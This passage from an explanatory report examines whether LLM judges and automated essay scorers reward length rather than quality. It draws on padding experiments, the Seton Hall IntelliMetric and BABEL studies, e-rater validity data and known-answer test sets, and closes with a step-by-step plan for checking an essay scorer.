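The original version measured the length of each reply and counted its headings, lists and pieces of bold text. It divided each difference by the two replies' total, so 200 extra words counted for more between short replies than between long ones. The regression estimates the strengths and style weights together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. In the operators' first analysis, length had by far the largest weight. The adjustment was optional until May 2025, when the site, now called Arena, made it the default for its main rankings.

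Because the regression includes each chatbot's strength, a positive weight for length means that a chatbot tends to do better than its usual record in comparisons where its reply is relatively long, not merely that strong chatbots write more. This could happen because voters like length for its own sake, or because a chatbot writes its longest replies when it has the most to say.

Style control adjusts only for the features on its list, so it would remove little of the effect that Hosking and colleagues found for an authoritative tone. It also does not make Arena an independent check on a length-controlled judge. If a developer applies the same kind of correction to both rankings, the rankings may agree more closely because both now leave out the same things, including any real advantage of thorough answers.

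### When longer answers say more

The main objection to all these methods is that they can remove deserved credit. For example, a traveller asks two chatbots whether she needs a visa. One explains the general rule, and the other also gives the exception that applies to her, which makes its answer both better and longer. A judge who prefers that answer because of the exception will appear to favour length, and an analyst who holds length fixed will discount part of a correct judgement.

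How much this matters depends on why scores and length are related, which we can't determine from the scores. The table describes three pairs of raters whose published results would be identical. In the first column, good answers are longer, and the raters respond only to quality. In the other two, length is unrelated to quality, but the raters reward longer answers.

| | Raters respond only to quality | Raters respond to quality and length | Raters respond to vocabulary and length |
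|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between quality and length | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight on quality | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Weight on length | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weight on vocabulary, unrelated to quality or length | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| **Agreement between the raters** | **0.64** | **0.64** | **0.64** |
| **Correlation between scores and length** | **0.60** | **0.60** | **0.60** |
| **Partial agreement, length held fixed** | **0.44** | **0.44** | **0.44** |
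| Validity | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0 |

A researcher who has only the scores and word counts sees the rows in bold. If all the variables follow normal distributions, these correlations determine everything else the researcher could calculate from the two raters' standardised scores and the lengths. All three pairs of raters would therefore show the same agreement within any length band, the same comparison with a word counter, and the same results for answers that beat longer ones. A more sophisticated regression or a million more essays wouldn't help, since they would only estimate the same three correlations more precisely.

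Agreement measured with length held fixed can understate or overstate how far raters agree about quality. For the raters who respond only to quality, holding length fixed lowers agreement from 0.64 to 0.44, even though length never influenced their scores. For the raters who respond to vocabulary and length, the remaining agreement is also 0.44, which could be mistaken for a shared judgement of quality but comes entirely from vocabulary.

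Adjusted win rates have the same weakness. If a chatbot's longer answers are better because they contain more useful information, the regression includes that benefit in the length weight. The adjustment then removes credit for information a thorough chatbot gave, and credits a terse chatbot as if its answers were longer, whether or not it had anything to add.

Publishing the adjusted and unadjusted win rates together makes the problem easier to manage. The unadjusted rate keeps the judge's credit for length, while the adjusted rate removes all of it. If one chatbot beats another on both, the dispute about length probably doesn't affect which is better. If the order changes, the developer knows that the conclusion depends on whether the extra length was useful. This reasoning assumes that the right amount of credit lies between none and what the judge gave. It could be higher, since some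 raters undervalue length, as the trainee teachers in Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment may have done.

### A proposal to separate the two kinds of agreement

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should establish whether human ratings reflect real preferences before training or checking models against them. In an appendix, they apply this to LLM judges and recommend an analysis "separating genuine shared assessment from shared invalidity", which partial agreement fails to do in the table. They don't carry out the analysis or describe how to do it.

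Their experiments instead test whether human annotators are consistent. One annotator gave the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a polite greeting, ratings of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

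Such inconsistency is a good reason to doubt individual ratings, but it can't by itself explain high agreement between people and a judge. That requires something that shifts both sets of ratings in the same direction, such as the wording of a prompt or the length of an answer.

Consistency checks don't detect a cue that raters always follow. Ghafouri and colleagues make the general point that an annotator may apply a mistaken interpretation of the criteria in the same way every time. A rater who scores essays by word count would pass a test that repeats essays or rewords them at the same length. To separate agreement about length from agreement about quality, researchers would have to change an essay's length while keeping its useful content the same, or obtain a measure of quality that doesn't come from the raters.

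## Experiments and outside evidence that show what raters respond to

An evaluator can test what raters respond to by changing a piece of work and having it scored again, or by comparing scores with evidence that doesn't come from other raters. Agreement statistics provide neither kind of evidence. ETS acknowledges that researchers know little about what goes on in a rater's mind, and that this could undermine confidence in programs meant to imitate human ratings.

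The three pairs of raters whose published results would be identical, however carefully a researcher analysed them, would give different results in these tests.

| | Raters respond only to quality | Raters respond to quality and length | Raters respond to vocabulary and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score if length rises by one standard deviation and quality stays the same | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
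| Change in score if quality rises by one standard deviation and length stays the same | +0.80 | +0.53 | 0 |
| Correlation with a perfect outside measure of quality | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0 |

Changing only the length shows whether raters reward length, but not whether they also recognise quality. To test that, the evaluator has to change the quality too, or find an outside measure of it.

### Padding and truncating answers

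Lengthening a single text avoids a weakness of Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment, which relied on expert scores to match the quality of short and long essays. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five LLM judges this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers, each with a basic version (64 words on average) and an expanded one (178 words on average) meant to add elaboration but no new facts. For another 25 pairs, Soumik cut complete answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of their length.

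Padding preference is the share of the 50 pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A judge that only counted words would have a padding preference of +1.00 and would always choose the complete answer over the truncated one. A judge that recognised useful content and ignored length would also choose the complete answer, but its padding preference would be near zero. A judge that responded to neither would have a padding preference near zero and choose the complete answer half the time. High accuracy on truncated answers is therefore evidence that a judge recognises useful content only if the judge doesn't also prefer padding.

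| Judge | Padding preference, simple prompt | Accuracy on truncated answers, simple prompt | Padding preference, combined prompt | Agreement with human votes, simple prompt | Agreement with human votes, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
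| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

With the simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o behaved most like a judge that recognises content and ignores length. The two Gemini models and Llama tended to choose the longer answer, though much less consistently than a judge that only counts words. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and the developers have since released newer models.

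The padding results are imprecise. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one, and Flash's +0.24 means it chose the longer answer in 12 more pairs than the shorter one. Chance could explain either result, unless the judges recorded many ties. Chance is a less likely explanation for Gemini Pro's difference of 20 pairs and Llama's difference of 22.

The truncated answers also had an obvious flaw besides their length. Although Soumik cut them at the end of a sentence, an explanation that stops two-fifths of the way through may look unfinished even to a judge that can't tell whether the missing part mattered.

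### When padding changes quality

Soumik counted a tie as the correct verdict on the padded pairs, but an expanded answer can be better without adding a fact. A beginner may need a step spelled out that an expert would skip. Elaboration can also make an answer worse by making the useful sentence harder to find, and Soumik accordingly suggests that a judge sensitive to quality might slightly favour the shorter version. No human readers checked whether the two versions were equally good, so some of Llama's +0.44 may reflect a real difference in quality.

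In 16 of the 50 pairs, Flash's supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by which answer was longer, so a judge that chose the longer answer in one of them was choosing the original, not a padded version.

One solution is to make changes that can't deserve a higher score, as Zheng and colleagues did with their padded lists. A judge that prefers the repetitive version is wrong, no matter how much one thinks length should count.

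### Mitigations that raised agreement and padding preference

Soumik compared the simple prompt with eight alternatives. The combined prompt asked the judge to reason step by step and score five criteria. Like Zheng and colleagues, Soumik had each judge compare every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. On 400 comparisons from their MT-Bench questions, this raised agreement with human votes by 11.5 percentage points for Claude, 7.5 for Flash and 4.5 for Llama. The evidence for Llama's improvement is weaker because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Soumik made.

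The preference for padding rose for all three of these judges and for GPT-4o. It fell only for Gemini Pro, whose agreement with people hardly changed. The increases for Llama and Flash amount to only six pairs each, so they may be due to chance. But a developer who chose a prompt by its agreement with human votes would have adopted the combined prompt for Claude, which moved Claude from slightly preferring shorter answers to slightly preferring longer ones. Soumik found no strategy that consistently reduced the preference for length across all the judges.

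Some of the extra agreement probably came from ties. People recorded ties in 24% of the comparisons, while Flash and Llama each did so in 4% with the simple prompt. With the combined prompt, Flash's rate rose to 16% and Llama's to 20%, which gave them more chances to match the human ties. More ties can't explain Claude's improvement, because its tie rate fell from 24% to 12%.

Step-by-step reasoning was more effective at reducing a preference for formatting. Soumik gave the judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold text. With the simple prompt, Gemini Pro's preference for the formatted version was +0.76 and Claude's was +0.68, on the same scale as padding preference. Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict lowered these scores to +0.60 and +0.49.

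Soumik and a volunteer also chose between the versions in 30 of these pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the LLM judges and 53% for GPT-4o. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as expected by chance. If two judges each chose the formatted version 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of the pairs even if their choices were otherwise independent. Formatting could therefore produce high agreement between LLM judges on such pairs without making these two people agree more often than chance. Two annotators are too few to represent human readers generally, particularly when one of them designed the study.

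### The Seton Hall study of IntelliMetric

Researchers tested essay-scoring programs in similar ways long before LLM judges existed. Seton Hall University used the WritePlacer Plus test to place new students in writing courses, and Vantage Learning's IntelliMetric program scored the essays from 2 to 12. In *ACCUPLACER's Essay-Scoring Technology*, Jones reports that word count explained 85% of the variance in the scores of 221 essays from 2002 to 2004, equivalent to a correlation of 0.92.

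Jones, who helped direct the university's writing courses, then altered students' essays and submitted them again.

| Change | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Joined two essays together | 6 and 6 | 9 |
| Joined two essays that argued opposite positions | 7 and 7 | 10 |
| Joined two essays on different topics | 7 and 7 | 9 |
| Added redundant phrases, from 176 to 276 words | 6 | 8 |
| Put the sentences in random order | 8 | 8 |
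| Rearranged the paragraphs to spoil the argument | 7 | 7 |
| Corrected an essay whose errors were mostly in spelling and capitalisation | 6 | 8 |
| Corrected 46 errors of wording, grammar and spelling | 9 | 9 |

The redundant phrases are a fairly clean test of the effect of length, since Jones wrote them to add nothing useful. The shuffled sentences test the effect of quality at a fixed length. IntelliMetric's organisation score did not change when the sentences of one essay were shuffled or when the paragraphs of another were rearranged. The two essays on different topics received a 9 for focus when joined. However, IntelliMetric did more than count words, because correcting the spelling in one essay raised its score by two points.

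Each row comes from a single altered essay. IntelliMetric always gave the same text the same score, so the score changes aren't random error, but the same alterations might have affected other essays' scores differently.

Despite these results, the program's scores were close to human scores on ordinary essays. Jones and two other instructors read 138 of them, and their average score matched the program's exactly in 103 cases and differed by more than one point in only two. Jones concluded that IntelliMetric was generally reliable but not valid. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the instructors had first grouped the essays by the program's scores to learn its standard.

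Jones didn't report any blind scoring of the altered essays, so his experiments don't show whether people would have given the padded essay a higher mark. A dispute over an unaltered essay suggests that some experts applied the same standard as the program. IntelliMetric gave a 9, a passing score at most colleges, to an essay about computers with sentences so confused that Jones and his colleagues would have placed its writer in a more intensive course. They questioned the score with ACCUPLACER, the College Board testing service that offered WritePlacer Plus, whose chief reader agreed with it. Vantage Learning had trained IntelliMetric on scores from expert readers, so the program may have learned to give more weight to development than to readable sentences because those readers did. Jones couldn't check this because Vantage Learning kept its scoring method secret.

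### *Stumping e-rater* and the BABEL generator

ETS arranged a challenge to its own essay-scoring program, e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to write essays that the program would score too high or too low. Two trained readers scored the same essays, and the study measured the experts' success by the gap between the readers' scores and e-rater's. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than too low. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not evaluate essays accurately if a testing organisation used it alone for important decisions.

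ETS changed the program as a result. In a later summary, *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions flag essays with a certain kind of repetition and send them directly to human raters.

Like No More Marking's reviews of disagreements, the challenge couldn't reveal a weakness that e-rater shared with human readers.

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates wrote a program called BABEL that turned one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, reports that BABEL's essays received high scores from all four scoring programs the group could obtain, including e-rater and a classroom version of IntelliMetric. Perelman submitted 38 of the essays to an ETS practice website for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and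 16 received a 6. One of these contained the clause "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction".

Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, which suggests that length helped, but we would need the lengths of the 22 lower-scoring essays to know how much. Perelman tested only programs, and an attentive human reader would be very unlikely to give such an essay a 6. His results show that e-rater could give its highest score to a meaningless essay, but not that its scores for ordinary essays were wrong, because students who use rare words and write long paragraphs usually mean something by them.

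ETS responded with another flag, this one for BABEL's output, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018). Perelman objected that the flag was unnecessary because nobody could use BABEL in an examination room, and that e-rater still scored the essays generously. By his reading of their data, the newer version of e-rater gave most of the nonsense essays on one GRE task a 4. On another test, probably one for teachers, about three-quarters of 20,000 nonsense essays received a 5.

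A flag can keep an invalid score from counting, but it doesn't change which features raise the program's score. ETS has also described having human readers score essays alongside e-rater as a suitable compromise. A human reader would catch BABEL's nonsense, but is less protection against padding in a coherent essay because the reader may reward it too.

BABEL and the Seton Hall study both tested older programs that relied on counted features. A current language model may detect incoherence much more easily, but Soumik's results suggest that a judge can recognise a complete answer and still favour padding.

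### Comparing scores with other evidence of writing skill

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, looked for evidence outside the test. About 900 prospective graduate students each wrote two GRE essays, one giving their view on an issue and the other criticising an argument. They also submitted two papers from undergraduate courses and reported their grades, their writing accomplishments and how their writing compared with other students'. Two human readers and the automated scorer e-rater scored each GRE essay.

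| Other evidence of writing skill | Correlation with scores from two readers | Correlation with e-rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Course papers, as graded by trained essay readers | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Grades in courses that required much writing | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Students' comparison of their writing with their peers' | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Course papers, as graded by professors | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Writing accomplishments, such as publications | 0.07 | 0.09 |

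Because the two sets of correlations had a similar pattern, Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater and the readers measured similar aspects of writing, though they noted that e-rater's correlations were somewhat weaker. All the correlations are modest, partly because the other evidence is unreliable. The trained readers' grades for the two course papers had a combined reliability of 0.57. Correcting for this raises the human scores' correlation with the papers from 0.38 to about 0.50, and e-rater's from 0.24 to about 0.32.

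The published figures also show that where e-rater and the readers disagreed about the GRE essays, the readers' scores were more informative, which agreement alone couldn't have shown. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.74. With e-rater's scores held fixed, the readers' scores still correlated at 0.31 with the grades that trained readers gave the course papers. With the readers' scores held fixed, e-rater's scores correlated at −0.07 with those grades. The readers evidently responded to something that e-rater missed and that also affected the grades for the students' other writing. For grades in writing courses, the corresponding correlations were 0.22 for the readers and 0.03 for e-rater.

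A program's scores can also agree with outside evidence better than human scores do. Powers and colleagues describe a 1997 study of a program that scored writing based on the meanings of words. The program's scores correlated at 0.81 with a short-answer test of how well the writers understood their topic, while human scores correlated at 0.70. A developer who treated the human scores as correct would have counted some of the program's improvements as errors.

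### When outside evidence shares the cue

Powers and colleagues recognised in 2000 that human and automated scores might agree because they shared "largely irrelevant variation", and named essay length as a possible source of it in early programs. The version of e-rater they studied didn't count words directly, but Chodorow and Burstein later found that scores from an e-rater version of the same period explained little of the variance in human scores beyond what length explained.

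The scores that readers gave GRE essays correlated at 0.38 with the grades that trained essay readers gave students' course papers, but at only 0.16 with the grades that professors gave those papers. Trained readers may reward the same surface cues in both kinds of writing. But professors also grade knowledge of the subject and use different standards in different courses, which would weaken the correlation with their grades even if the trained readers judged writing perfectly.

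Scores can have a low correlation with outside evidence and still have no validity. Suppose quality and length are unrelated and each has a weight of 0.3 in course grades. The raters who respond only to vocabulary and length, with a weight of 0.6 on length, would have a validity of zero, but their scores would correlate with the grades at 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. This is slightly higher than the correlation between the readers' scores and the professors' grades.

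Powers and colleagues didn't report how well the GRE essays' word counts correlated with each kind of outside evidence, which would be a useful baseline. If word count predicted course grades as well as the readers' scores did, the grades would give little reason to think that the readers had recognised anything besides length. Evidence that contains no writing, such as the multiple-choice results from the SAT, isn't directly affected by a preference for long essays, but it covers less of what an essay is meant to test.

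### Test sets with known answers

For some tasks, an evaluator can establish which answer is better without asking raters which they prefer. Wu and Aji did this by planting factual errors in some of their answers. Zeng and colleagues' 2023 test set, LLMBar, uses the same principle. Soumik used 200 of its pairs, in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. A judge that always chose the superficially appealing answer would almost never be right, and one that chose at random would be right half the time.

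With the simple prompt, accuracy ranged from 66.5% for Llama to 83.5% for Gemini Pro. The judges therefore responded to more than superficial appeal, although we can't tell from their mistakes whether length, tone or something else misled them. LLMBar has been public for three years, so its pairs may be in newer models' training data.

The combined prompt raised Llama's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench by 4.5 points but lowered its accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points, to 53.5%. This is probably because of the rule that records a tie when a judge changes its verdict after the answers swap places. Ties matched many of the human votes, but a tie is always wrong on LLMBar. Asking Claude to reason before giving its verdict improved both its agreement with human votes and its accuracy on LLMBar, which rose from 74% to 87%.

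Soumik also mentions JudgeBench, a 2024 test set that uses harder questions with unambiguous answers. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues used known answers to study people and models together. Half of the 40 mathematics answers that their students assessed were wrong. Without justifications, the students were right 83.6% of the time, and three language models that reasoned briefly first averaged 85.0%. If the students and models made independent mistakes, their agreement would be:

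expected agreement = 0.836 × 0.850 + 0.164 × 0.150 = 0.735

If each rater accepts about half the answers, chance agreement is 0.50, and the raters' accuracy alone would produce a kappa of 0.47. The actual kappa between the models and the students was 0.48, so we can explain their agreement without supposing that a shared cue led them to the same mistakes.

The same calculation predicts a kappa of 0.43 when both groups saw the justifications and the models judged without extra reasoning. The actual kappa was 0.50, which is higher, as one would expect if persuasive justifications misled people and models about the same answers. But the difference is small, and it could also arise because some problems were harder for everyone. Both comparisons require knowing the correct answers.

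Zhu and colleagues also measured how well justifications helped models detect errors. They averaged the raters' accuracy over right and wrong answers equally, and over answers that were easy or hard to judge without a justification. On this measure, a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, even if 90% of the answers are right. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because raters missed their errors. More fluent justifications may have hidden those errors, or a strong model's remaining mistakes may have been harder to detect.

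Known answers exist mostly for tasks where quality means correctness, such as mathematics, factual questions or following an explicit instruction. They don't show which of two coherent essays argues better. A judge could score well on all these test sets and still overrate a padded essay, because it can't check an argument about school uniforms the way it can check a calculation.

### Checking one essay scorer

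An evaluator with one automated essay scorer to check could start with the tests that need only existing marks and leave the slowest until last:

1. Compare the scorer's agreement with human raters to a word counter's, then hold length fixed, to see how much of the agreement length could explain.
2. Lengthen about 50 essays by repeating points they already make, and score both versions. Any average rise is undeserved. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of half a point, 50 essays are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.14 points.
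3. Make the content of the same essays worse without changing their length, for example by shuffling the sentences or replacing sound evidence with irrelevant facts. The scores should fall. A program that gave every essay the same mark would pass the padding test but fail this one.
4. Mix the original and altered essays in with ordinary ones and give them to human raters, with no rater seeing two versions of the same essay. If the human marks also rise with padding, the evaluator shouldn't use them to correct the scorer.
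5. Compare the scores with the students' later coursework, graded by people who didn't mark the essays, and calculate how well word count alone predicts the same grades.

The last comparison may take a year or more because the students have to write the coursework first. If the scorer gives higher scores for repetition or doesn't lower them for shuffled sentences, its developers can start correcting it before those results arrive.
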